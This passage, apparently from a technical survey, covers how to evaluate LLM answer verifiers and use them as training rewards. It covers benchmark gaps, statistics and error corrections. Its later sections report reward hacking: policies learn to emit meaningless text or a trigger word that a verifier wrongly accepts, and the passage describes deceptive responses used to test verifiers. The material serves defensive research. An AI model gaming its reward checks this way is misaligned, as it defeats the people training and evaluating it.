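The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, is 96.85% accurate on the VAR test set, which xVerify's developers built. Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy on VerifierBench as 79.8% and its F1 score as 70.0%. The model is the same, so the gap in accuracy must come from the test sets.

Much of xVerify's 17-point drop from VAR to VerifierBench occurs because VerifierBench's developers left out the easy cases. GPT-4o, which was not trained on either dataset, drops by 20 points, so overfitting to VAR can't be the main reason for xVerify's drop.

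Both scores can be accurate for the same verifier. The 79.8% is an average over four subject areas, and accuracy over all 2,817 cases is about 77.6%. If 10% of ordinary responses are as hard as those in VerifierBench, and xVerify is 99% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 77.6%, or 96.9%, which is almost exactly its VAR score. If 30% were that hard, it would be 92.6%. A team can't use either score to predict accuracy in ordinary use unless it knows how many of its own responses are hard.

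Labelling rules explain a smaller part of the gap. For example, VAR accepts a response that gives the right answer and then breaks off while checking it, but VerifierBench counts it as invalid. Misjudging all 199 of VerifierBench's invalid cases would lower xVerify's score by only 7 points. Stricter rules on simplification and output format could lower it by a few more.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

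Two unrelated groups have published test sets called VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 sources and used a language model to sort them by answer type: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text. They sampled 2,000 questions of each type and had 22 models answer them. Llama-3.3-70B provisionally labelled each response correct or wrong, and the researchers chose two of each for every question. At least two people then labelled each chosen response, and another person settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response.

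The best model on this set, gpt-oss-120b, is 95.85% accurate. Removing the reference answers lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points.

VerifyBench-Hard, from the same group, started with about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models. Five strong models judged the responses, and the researchers kept cases where the judges split three to two. People labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 entered the final set. As with VerifierBench, this selection nearly guarantees low scores for the models used as judges. At most three of the five can be right on a case with a three-to-two split, so their average accuracy on such cases cannot exceed 60%. They averaged 60.6% on the final set, presumably because some of their verdicts changed when they ran again.

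Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2026) built the other *VerifyBench* from 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B wrote all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens. Two people labelled each response, and a third reviewed the labels. Annotator agreement was 0.88 to 0.92.

The researchers gave every verifier xVerify's prompt, which favours the xVerify models. When verifiers could write up to 4,000 tokens, the best xVerify model was 90.86% accurate, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't trained as a verifier, was 91.11% accurate. The biology results need caution because the paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject, but nearly all the biology accuracies are exact multiples of 1/249, and the overall scores also fit a biology set of about 249 questions. One model wrote every response, so the results also don't measure how well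 a verifier handles the way other models write answers.

### Where a small verifier falls short

The table compares the smallest xVerify model with GPT-4o on two test sets, VAR and VerifierBench. GPT-4o gave direct verdicts. Each test set's developers ran their own comparison, and the two groups used different versions of GPT-4o.

| Test set | Selection of cases | xVerify-0.5B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
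| VAR test set | Easy and hard cases from familiar sources | 96.85% | 96.39% |
| VAR generalisation set | Unfamiliar question sets and some new models | 95.53% | 96.18% |
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | One correct and one wrong response per question | 82.50% | 93.15% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Cases on which five models split three to two | 78.10% | 72.60% |
| VerifierBench | Cases on which models disagreed | 79.8% | 76.4% |

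The VerifyBench result shows that selection isn't the whole explanation. The benchmark's main set isn't filtered for disagreement, yet xVerify-0.5B is 14 points less accurate there than on VAR, while GPT-4o is only 3 points less accurate. The larger xVerify-8B scores 91.95%. The smallest model therefore has a weakness that VAR's generalisation set did not show, perhaps because the same team built that set with the same prompt formats and question types.

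On the two sets of disputed cases, xVerify-0.5B seems to beat GPT-4o, but its lead comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. On VerifyBench-Hard it judges 55 more cases correctly overall. It is 71 ahead on multiple choice and 16 behind on everything else, and on numbers it is 60.3% accurate to GPT-4o's 71.4%. VerifierBench shows the same pattern:

| Answer type | Cases | xVerify-0.5B accuracy / F1 | GPT-4o accuracy / F1 | CompassVerifier-32B accuracy / F1 |
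|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 95.7 / 96.6 | 80.0 / 81.9 | 96.2 / 97.0 |
| Sequence | 468 | 85.5 / 35.0 | 86.8 / 35.4 | 93.2 / 74.6 |
| Number | 434 | 63.6 / 37.8 | 63.6 / 29.5 | 80.9 / 74.7 |
| Short text | 354 | 64.7 / 36.6 | 79.7 / 54.4 | 88.4 / 79.8 |
| Formula | 343 | 60.8 / 22.0 | 67.2 / 11.0 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
| Several parts | 281 | 66.9 / 25.6 | 63.7 / 37.0 | 93.6 / 89.2 |
| Yes or no | 46 | 67.4 / 59.5 | 65.2 / 63.6 | 95.7 / 95.8 |

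The half-billion-parameter model nearly matches a verifier 64 times its size on multiple-choice answers. It is about 69% accurate on the other answer types combined. A team that checks only multiple-choice answers could reasonably use it, but a team that checks formulas should not.

CompassVerifier-32B has its lowest F1 scores on formulas and sequences. A sequence has to match the reference element by element, so one misplaced item makes it wrong. Yan and colleagues found that verifiers often rejected correct answers with several values because they listed the values in a different order, even when the order didn't matter. GPT-4o was 94.8% accurate on numerical answers in general, 87.1% on those with several values, and 78.1% on equations.

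### When accuracy hides the errors

Sequences look fairly easy to check when measured by accuracy, but very hard when measured by F1 score. The published scores imply that only 47 to 70 of the 468 sequence responses are correct, so a program that rejected every response would be 85% to 90% accurate. xVerify-0.5B does no better, with an accuracy of 85.5%. On formulas, it is less accurate than the same program, which would be at least 65% accurate.

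The mathematics questions in VAR's generalisation set have the same problem. Chen and colleagues report that xVerify-0.5B has an accuracy of 91.94% and an F1 score of 80.00% on them. A verifier that rejected every answer would have an accuracy of about 79%, and xVerify-0.5B missed between a fifth and a quarter of the correct answers. DeepSeek's rule-based checker has an accuracy of 79.83% on the same questions, but its F1 score is 11.69% because it accepted only about 26 of roughly 400 correct answers.

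A verifier's accuracy, precision and F1 can change just because the test set has more wrong responses in it. The simplest remedy is to report two rates that don't have this problem. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests models on a different task, judging whether mathematical proofs are valid, and reports results for valid and invalid proofs separately. (Its test set, VerifierBench, is unrelated to Liu and colleagues'.) Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

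### Changing the prompt

With the prompt supplied with VerifyBench, all three CompassVerifier models stayed above 86% on VerifyBench-Hard, while xVerify could not follow the instructions.

CompassVerifier-32B scored 2.9 points lower on VerifyBench-Hard with a different prompt than with its own, and nearly all of its additional errors were correct answers that it rejected. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it rejected about 70 of the 291 correct responses with its own prompt and about 100 with the new one. It accepted about 32 wrong responses both times, so the new prompt made it stricter without making it better at catching wrong answers.

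A prompt that raises a verifier's score on one test set can lower it on another. When Zheng and colleagues tested an adapted version of xVerify's prompt, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 85.9% to 79.5% on VerifyBench-Hard but rose from 70.3% to 78.1% on SCI-VerifyBench.

Prompts and settings can matter more than the choice of model. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% in tests by Yan and colleagues and 83.4% in tests by Zheng and colleagues. A new verifier's large lead over a badly prompted general model may therefore disappear when the general model gets a better prompt.

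Two papers may also calculate a score differently. CompassVerifier-32B has an accuracy of 90.8% on VerifierBench in Liu and colleagues' paper and 89.9% in Zheng and colleagues'. The first figure weights the four subject areas equally, and weighting them by their number of cases gives 89.9%. The F1 scores are harder to reconcile. For the same verifier on VerifyBench-Hard, Zheng and colleagues report 88.30% accuracy and an F1 score of 85.86%. If that F1 score were for the "correct" label alone, the verifier would have accepted about 355 correct responses, but the benchmark has only 291. The figure is probably an average over both labels, so it isn't comparable with F1 scores from the other papers.

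### Judging a claimed lead

Chen and colleagues report that their three-billion-parameter verifier reached 97.27% accuracy on the VAR test set, compared with 96.95% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. The verifier judged 20 more of the 6,122 examples correctly.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers drew a new sample of the same size. For the difference between two independent accuracies, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n examples, it is:

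SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error is 0.30 percentage points, so the lead of 0.32 points is about one standard error, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. Two equally accurate verifiers would differ by at least this much nearly 30% of the time.

However, the two verifiers judged the same examples, so their results aren't independent. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, ignores every example that both verifiers got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only xVerify got right and c the number that only GPT-4o got right. The test statistic is:

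z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

xVerify made 167 errors and GPT-4o made 187, so b − c = 20, but the published totals don't give b + c. If the two models had no errors in common, b + c would be 354 and z would be 1.06, which is not significant. If they shared 125 errors, b + c would be 104 and z would be 1.96, the usual threshold. xVerify's lead is therefore significant only if GPT-4o also made at least three-quarters of xVerify's errors. Anyone with both sets of verdicts could check this in a few minutes, so developers should publish the verdict on every example.

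Even a paired test can overstate the evidence if many examples share a question. The VAR test set has 444 examples from two mathematics competitions. Chen and colleagues' dataset table lists 24 test questions from those competitions, which is about 18 responses per question. The usual correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. With a correlation of 0.3, the 444 examples provide about as much information as 71 independent ones.

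A more general solution is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. For a verifier, the groups would be questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to analyse pairs of peer-review comments, many of which came from the same paper. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied.

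Chance can considerably affect a verifier's measured accuracy when the test set is small. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 316 cases from VerifyBench-Hard, and an accuracy of 88% on that many cases has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Feng and colleagues averaged CoSineVerifier's accuracy over three runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the verifier's output but not the uncertainty from the limited number of cases.

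Choosing the best of many models also inflates its score. Chen and colleagues trained 14 verifiers. If all 14 were equally good and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the highest score on the VAR test set about 0.4 points above the average. Their errors overlap, so the real effect is smaller, but a team that picks a model using one test set should measure its accuracy on another.

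### How verifier errors distort a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers a share p of a benchmark's questions correctly. The verifier accepts some of these correct answers and some of the wrong ones, and the reported score is the sum of the two:

observed score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

A verifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3% would give a model with a true score of 60% a measured score of 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.03, or 58.2%. It would give a model with a true score of 10% a measured score of 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 12.2%. It therefore understates the stronger model's score and overstates the weaker model's. The errors cancel at a true score of 37.5%, where the verifier wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts.

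The verifier also shrinks the gaps between models' scores. Each extra point of true score adds 0.92 points to the observed score, because 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. The models' ranking stays the same if the verifier has the same error rates for all of them.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

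estimated true score = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the strong model, this is (0.582 − 0.03) / 0.92, or 60%. The team has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses with human labels.

The correction can add more uncertainty than the bias it removes. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong responses. The corrected score of 60% then has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the uncorrected score, while the correction removes a bias of 1.8 points. With 1,000 calibration responses of each kind, the margin would be about 3.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the calibration error and a method for deciding how many responses of each kind to label. At a true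 score of 60%, errors in the sensitivity matter more, so most of the labels should go to correct responses.

The formula is unreliable for weak verifiers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.10, and a one-point error in the observed score moves the estimate by ten points.

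It also fails when the observed rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for failures in a deployed agent and reported none in one batch. Without independent human labels, nobody could put an upper limit on the true failure rate. The same paper adds that the error rates and the score must refer to the same unit. For example, if a benchmark counts a question as solved when any of eight responses is correct, error rates for single responses can't be used directly.

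### When error rates differ

The most serious limit is that a verifier's error rates depend on what it checks. The table shows this with counts calculated from Xuzhao Li and colleagues' published accuracy and recall for xVerify-8B, which read QwQ-32B's full responses.

| Subject | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | QwQ-32B's true score | Score according to xVerify-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
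| Mathematics | 56% | 4% | 36% | 23% |
| Chemistry | 97% | 4% | 34% | 36% |
| Biology | 91% | 15% | 45% | 49% |
| Physics | 93% | 7% | 88% | 82% |

xVerify-8B is 90% accurate overall, but it would cut the mathematics score by more than a third. Correcting that score with the average error rates across all four subjects makes it slightly worse. Overall, the verifier accepts 85.5% of correct answers and 5.0% of wrong ones, and with these rates the correction changes the mathematics score from 22.6% to 21.9%. The true score is 36.2%. Each subject needs its own calibration.

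The same problem arises between models. For example, two models might both answer 60% of questions correctly, but the verifier accepts 98% of correct answers from the one that writes plainly and only 88% from the one that often uses unusual notation. If the false-positive rate is 3% for both, their observed scores are 60% and 54%. Correcting both with a shared sensitivity of 95% gives 62.0% and 55.4%, which widens the gap from 6 points to 6.5 when it should be zero.

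*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that shared calibration assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. This assumption often won't hold for verifiers, since rule-based checkers already reject more correct answers from stronger models. The study of AI reviewers had to make a similar assumption because its calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews. The researchers applied error rates from other pairs to the human pairs and described this as plausible but untested.

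Another estimator avoids the assumption by using human labels for each model. In its simplest form, it starts with the percentage of a sample of the model's responses that people mark correct, then adds the verifier's acceptance rate on the whole benchmark minus its acceptance rate on that sample. Suppose people mark 60% of 200 responses correct, and the verifier accepts 57% of the same 200 and 58.2% of the whole benchmark. The estimate is 60% + (58.2% − 57%), or 61.2%. PPI++ refines this by multiplying the added term by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. Because every model needs new human labels, the method makes most sense when a close comparison matters.

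### A test procedure

A team can combine these methods into one test of its own verifier:

1. Set aside whole questions before training, along with every translation, rewording and altered copy. Include some question sets that supplied no training data.
2. Collect responses from models that supplied no training responses, including at least one as strong as the models the verifier will check. Use several prompt formats.
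3. Have two or three other verifiers judge all the responses, and divide the responses into those on which they agree and those on which they don't. Draw a random sample from each group. The disputed sample will contain more errors to study, and the agreed sample will show how often all the verifiers make the same mistake.
4. Have two people label each sampled response independently, using the written matching rules and without seeing any verdicts. A third person should settle disagreements and flag faulty references.
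5. Freeze the verifier, its prompt, its threshold and the code that reads its output before running the test, as Zhao and colleagues did with AutoVerifier. Count any output that the code can't read as an error, and report how many there were.
6. Report sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each answer type. With 200 correct responses of a given type, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, weight the agreed and disputed samples by the size of the groups they came from.
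7. Run the same cases through a rule-based verifier, an untrained model of the same size with a carefully written prompt, and a program that rejects everything. Compare the verifiers with a paired test, and resample by question to get the margins of error.
8. Repeat the test with a reworded prompt if other people will write their own prompts for the verifier.

If disputed responses make up 10% of the total, and the verifier is 99% accurate on the agreed sample and 78% on the disputed one, its estimated accuracy in ordinary use is 96.9%. The team should recalculate this figure when it starts checking a new model, because the share of disputed responses may change even if the verifier stays the same.

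## Using the verifier as a reward in training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several responses to each question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Most published experiments with verifiers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works this way.

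### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question, three correct and five wrong. The table shows each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Liu and colleagues calculated advantages this way and also used groups of eight.

| | All verdicts right | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
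| Correct responses that the verifier accepts | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Wrong responses that the verifier rejects | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| The misjudged response | – | +0.5 instead of −0.375 | −0.25 instead of +0.625 |

A false positive reinforces a wrong response as strongly as a correct one. It also raises the average reward, which weakens the reinforcement of the correct responses. A false negative lowers the training signal for a correct response by as much as a false positive raises it for a wrong one.

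The effects of the two errors differ more on hard questions. If all eight responses are wrong, accurate verdicts give every response an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing. One false positive gives that response an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven −0.125, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. Versions of GRPO that also divide by the standard deviation make this worse, raising the wrong response's advantage to 2.65, compared with 1.29 for a correct response in the table's first column. If only one response is correct and the verifier rejects it, every reward is zero, so the policy misses a chance to learn but is not trained toward a wrong answer.

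### Gains over rule-based rewards

In a December 2025 revision of the xVerify paper, Chen and colleagues added an experiment that used the seven-billion-parameter verifier as a reward. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 20,400 questions from six sets covering mathematics, multiple choice, reading comprehension, science and news topics. For comparison, they trained the same policies with Math-Verify as the reward. The policy wrote five responses to each question in each of 15 passes through the data, so each run required 1.53 million checks. With a 7B verifier, those checks would cost about $430 under the earlier cost assumptions. People graded the final answers on seven test sets.

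Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.6% before training, 72.2% after training with Math-Verify and 73.0% after training with xVerify. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 57.2%, 60.4% and 61.2%. xVerify's lead was 0.8 points in both cases. With about 250 questions in most of the test sets, the standard error of such a difference is 1.3 to 1.5 points if the results are independent, so chance could explain either lead. The learning curves are slightly stronger evidence for xVerify, since Qwen and Llama both reached their final accuracy in fewer steps with it.

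The 18-point gain over the untrained Qwen model is weak evidence of the verifier's quality. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the right answers. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. It is more useful to train the same policy with each of two verifiers and compare the results.

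Liu and colleagues made that comparison with CompassVerifier and found a much larger gap. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Open-S1, a set of hard mathematics problems, after removing every problem with an integer answer. The table gives the policy's accuracy with each reward, averaged over 32 attempts at each test question.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
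| None (before training) | 34.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Math-Verify | 63.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Su and colleagues' trained 7B verifier | 80.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | 81.2% | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 19.6% | 15.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3% | 21.2% | 17.2% |

On MATH500, the policy trained with CompassVerifier-7B scored 19 points higher than the one trained with Math-Verify. Liu and colleagues graded all the final tests with Math-Verify, so the grading did not favour CompassVerifier.

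### Why the two gaps differ

The choice of training questions probably explains most of the difference. Removing questions with integer answers leaves a larger share of the fractions, roots and longer expressions that rules often misjudge. Chen and colleagues' questions mostly have short answers, such as a number, an option or a topic label.

The policy can also learn to write those short answers in a form that the rules can read. On the fixed responses in VAR, Math-Verify accepted none of the correct answers to classification questions. During training, the policy began putting its answers in the LaTeX box that Math-Verify expects. This change fixes many false negatives without making the answers wrong, though Chen and colleagues call it reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' prompt already required the box, so a change of format could raise their policy's reward less. Their policy could not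 easily avoid false negatives caused by the mathematics itself.

False negatives are especially harmful when the policy is weak. Suppose it answers 10% of questions correctly, and the errors are independent. With accurate verdicts, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded response. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, that share falls to 34%, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups. A run with a fixed number of steps can then leave the policy performing well below the level it might have reached with more training.

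The 19-point gap is therefore not typical of rule-based rewards. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with only Math-Verify as the reward on DeepscaleR, a mathematics dataset from which they had not removed problems with integer answers, and it reached 80.0% on MATH500. That model was larger and started from 64.6%, so the two runs are only roughly comparable.

Huang and colleagues then used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejected, without training it as a verifier. The policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit with TinyV. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting false negatives raised the trained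 policy's score from 51.82% to 54.46%.

### The small lead over a prompted judge

CompassVerifier-7B's lead over a prompted judge is much smaller than its lead over rules. The policy trained with it scored 82.2% on MATH500, against 81.6% for the policy trained with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. Its leads of 1.6 and 1.9 points on the two AIME tests each amount to about half a question out of 30. Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so it is not clear that the trained verifier produced a better policy. CompassVerifier-7B did match a judge more than four times its size, which matters for the compute needed in a long run.

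CompassVerifier-7B is 87.5% accurate on VerifierBench and Qwen2.5-32B only 63.8%, which would have suggested a much larger advantage in training. But VerifierBench leaves out the easy cases, and the way its developers chose the rest keeps Qwen2.5-32B's score low. Most responses in training are easier to judge, so the two verifiers probably gave the same reward much more often than those scores suggest.

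Feng and colleagues also report that training with CoSineVerifier, which can run code, led to better results on both AIME tests than training with rule-based or other model-based verifiers. This comparison, like the others, measures the policy's final accuracy, which depends on more than the verifier's accuracy.

### When the policy learns what the verifier wrongly accepts

During training, the policy's responses change in reaction to the verifier, unlike the responses in a test set, which other models wrote before the verifier existed. If the verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of output, the policy receives a reward whenever it produces one. It then produces more of them, which earns more rewards. An error that occurs once in 10,000 test cases can eventually affect most of the training data.

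Huang and colleagues observed this with their own verifier. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on analyses that ended in the right verdict. On answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then used the fine-tuned model instead of the original to recheck Math-Verify's rejections during training.

To check the rewards' accuracy, the researchers had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to grade the responses. The verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply. GPT-4o's rewards later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output stray symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier marked as correct.

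With the fine-tuned verifier, the policy's best average on the six benchmarks was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% it reached with rules alone and below the 57.3% with the less accurate, untrained model. On the harder Skywork-OR1 questions, the fine-tuned verifier lowered the score from 58.7% to 55.5%.

The researchers then tested other verifiers directly by pairing each of 471 questions with 13 kinds of deceptive response that did not answer it. The table compares each verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses with the highest rate at which it accepted any of six representative kinds of deceptive response.

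| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Highest rate of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 80% | 55% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 84% | 51% | 11.5% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B (based on Llama) | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

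An accurate verifier can still be easy to fool. General-verifier had the best recall in the table but was much easier to fool than the smallest xVerify model. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted an average of 12.0% of the deceptive responses, compared with 1.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B.

The xVerify models give their verdicts directly, while the others write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a deceptive response can lead the written reasoning to the wrong verdict, and that training only on the two labels teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison includes only two direct verifiers, and both were trained on VAR. Something in that data could account for their resistance to deceptive responses.

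A training run with xVerify-3B as the verifier supported the result. The average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 without collapsing late in training. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend direct verifiers for training. Their recommendation conflicts with the evidence that reasoning and tools improve verdicts on formulas and scientific answers, so a team that needs a reasoning verifier for those cases should first test whether it can be deceived.

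A training run with no sign of reward hacking also doesn't prove that the verifier is robust. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted many deceptive responses in the direct test, but the policy trained with it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues think their policy was not capable enough to discover it. A stronger policy or a longer run might do so.

### Teaching the verifier to reject contentless responses

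The most direct remedy is to also train the verifier on responses that contain no answer, labeled as incorrect. These can be meaningless text or the opening of a real response, cut off before it reaches an answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, adding truncated responses reduced false positives on known deceptive outputs to 0.1%. But the researchers measured this on a fixed set of outputs and did not train a policy against the improved verifier.

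Another group searched for short outputs that a judge wrongly accepted, fine-tuned the judge to reject them, and ran reinforcement learning with ten random seeds. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new outputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the search and fine-tuning have to be repeated as new weaknesses appear.

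Such examples can introduce their own bias. If every very short response in the training data is incorrect, the verifier may learn to reject a response that consists only of the right option letter. The team should include short correct responses and pair the contentless ones with many different questions and reference answers. The team can also keep a few kinds of contentless response out of the training data and test the verifier on them to see whether it has learned the general rule or only the particular examples.

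A simple program can also give a reward of 0 to any response that is empty, consists only of punctuation or repeats the same text many times. These responses never reach the verifier, so it cannot mistakenly mark them correct.

### How much random error training can tolerate

Exploitation is a severe problem, but ordinary mistakes may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python programming problems and scored each program with three tests per problem. They deliberately corrupted these rewards, and evaluated the model on 90 other problems with uncorrupted rewards.

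The main experiment reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups, so that passing programs were marked as failing and failing ones as passing. With no errors, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered it by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The true losses could be larger than these averages, since the 95% confidence interval at the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

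The arithmetic explains why the policy can still learn. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is the correct advantage and p is the chance of a reversal, the expected advantage is:

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.20, the expected advantage is 0.6A, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. At p = 0.50, the expected advantage is zero. This calculation ignores GRPO's limits on the size of each update and the separate penalty for badly formatted answers, which also affect the real result.

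Errors in individual responses did more harm than errors in whole groups at the same rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups and 0.900 with no errors. One likely reason is that when all the programs in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them equal rewards, so no program gains an advantage. But if each of eight wrong programs has a 10% chance of a false positive, there is a 57% chance that at least one will receive a reward.

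These results do not show that a verifier with a 20% error rate is good enough, because Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up in training. A mistake in one pass was usually absent in the next, whereas a real verifier that cannot read intervals will reject them every time. The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judges differed in both the number and kinds of errors they made, and each result comes from a single run.

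### Random and systematic errors

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi reconcile much of the conflicting evidence by distinguishing random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on something else in the question or response, such as the format of the answer.

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
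|---|---|---|
| Random | The verifier misjudges one response in ten, whatever it contains | Slower learning, and sometimes a lower final score |
| Systematic false negative | The verifier rejects every interval | No learning from those questions, or a change of format to suit the verifier |
| Systematic false positive that the policy cannot trigger | A wrong reference answer makes the verifier accept the same wrong answer | A gradual loss of accuracy |
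| Systematic false positive that the policy can trigger | The verifier accepts responses with no content | A stalled score or a collapse |

For random errors, the survey gives a measure of how much of the learning signal remains:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is also the factor by which a verifier shrinks the gaps between models' benchmark scores. A verifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3% has a J of 0.92, so random errors would reduce the average advantage by 8%. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, training moves the policy in the wrong direction.

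Policies can learn even when J is low. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the formula does not predict the result for every model.

J also weights the two kinds of error equally, though they may not be equally harmful. In a code-generation experiment with J held at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. The invented threshold table in the section on fine-tuning shows how this could affect the choice of threshold. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 give almost the same J (0.76 and 0.77), but the higher one is probably safer for training because its false-positive rate is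 3% rather than 22%. Gupta and Joshi still consider it unresolved whether to favour precision or maximise J, and Plesner and colleagues say that their own tests with unequal error rates cannot settle the question.

A systematic false positive can ruin a training run even if it is rare at first. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers made the verifier accept any response that contained a particular word. The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, because it brought too little extra reward. The danger therefore depends on how often the policy produces the trigger by chance and how reliably the verifier rewards it, and an average error rate measures neither.

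Systematic false negatives usually do less damage, but they can keep the policy from learning whole topics. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based verifier's failures on eight responses to the same question, although question difficulty may explain some of this. If the verifier rejects every correct response to a question, more attempts will not help.

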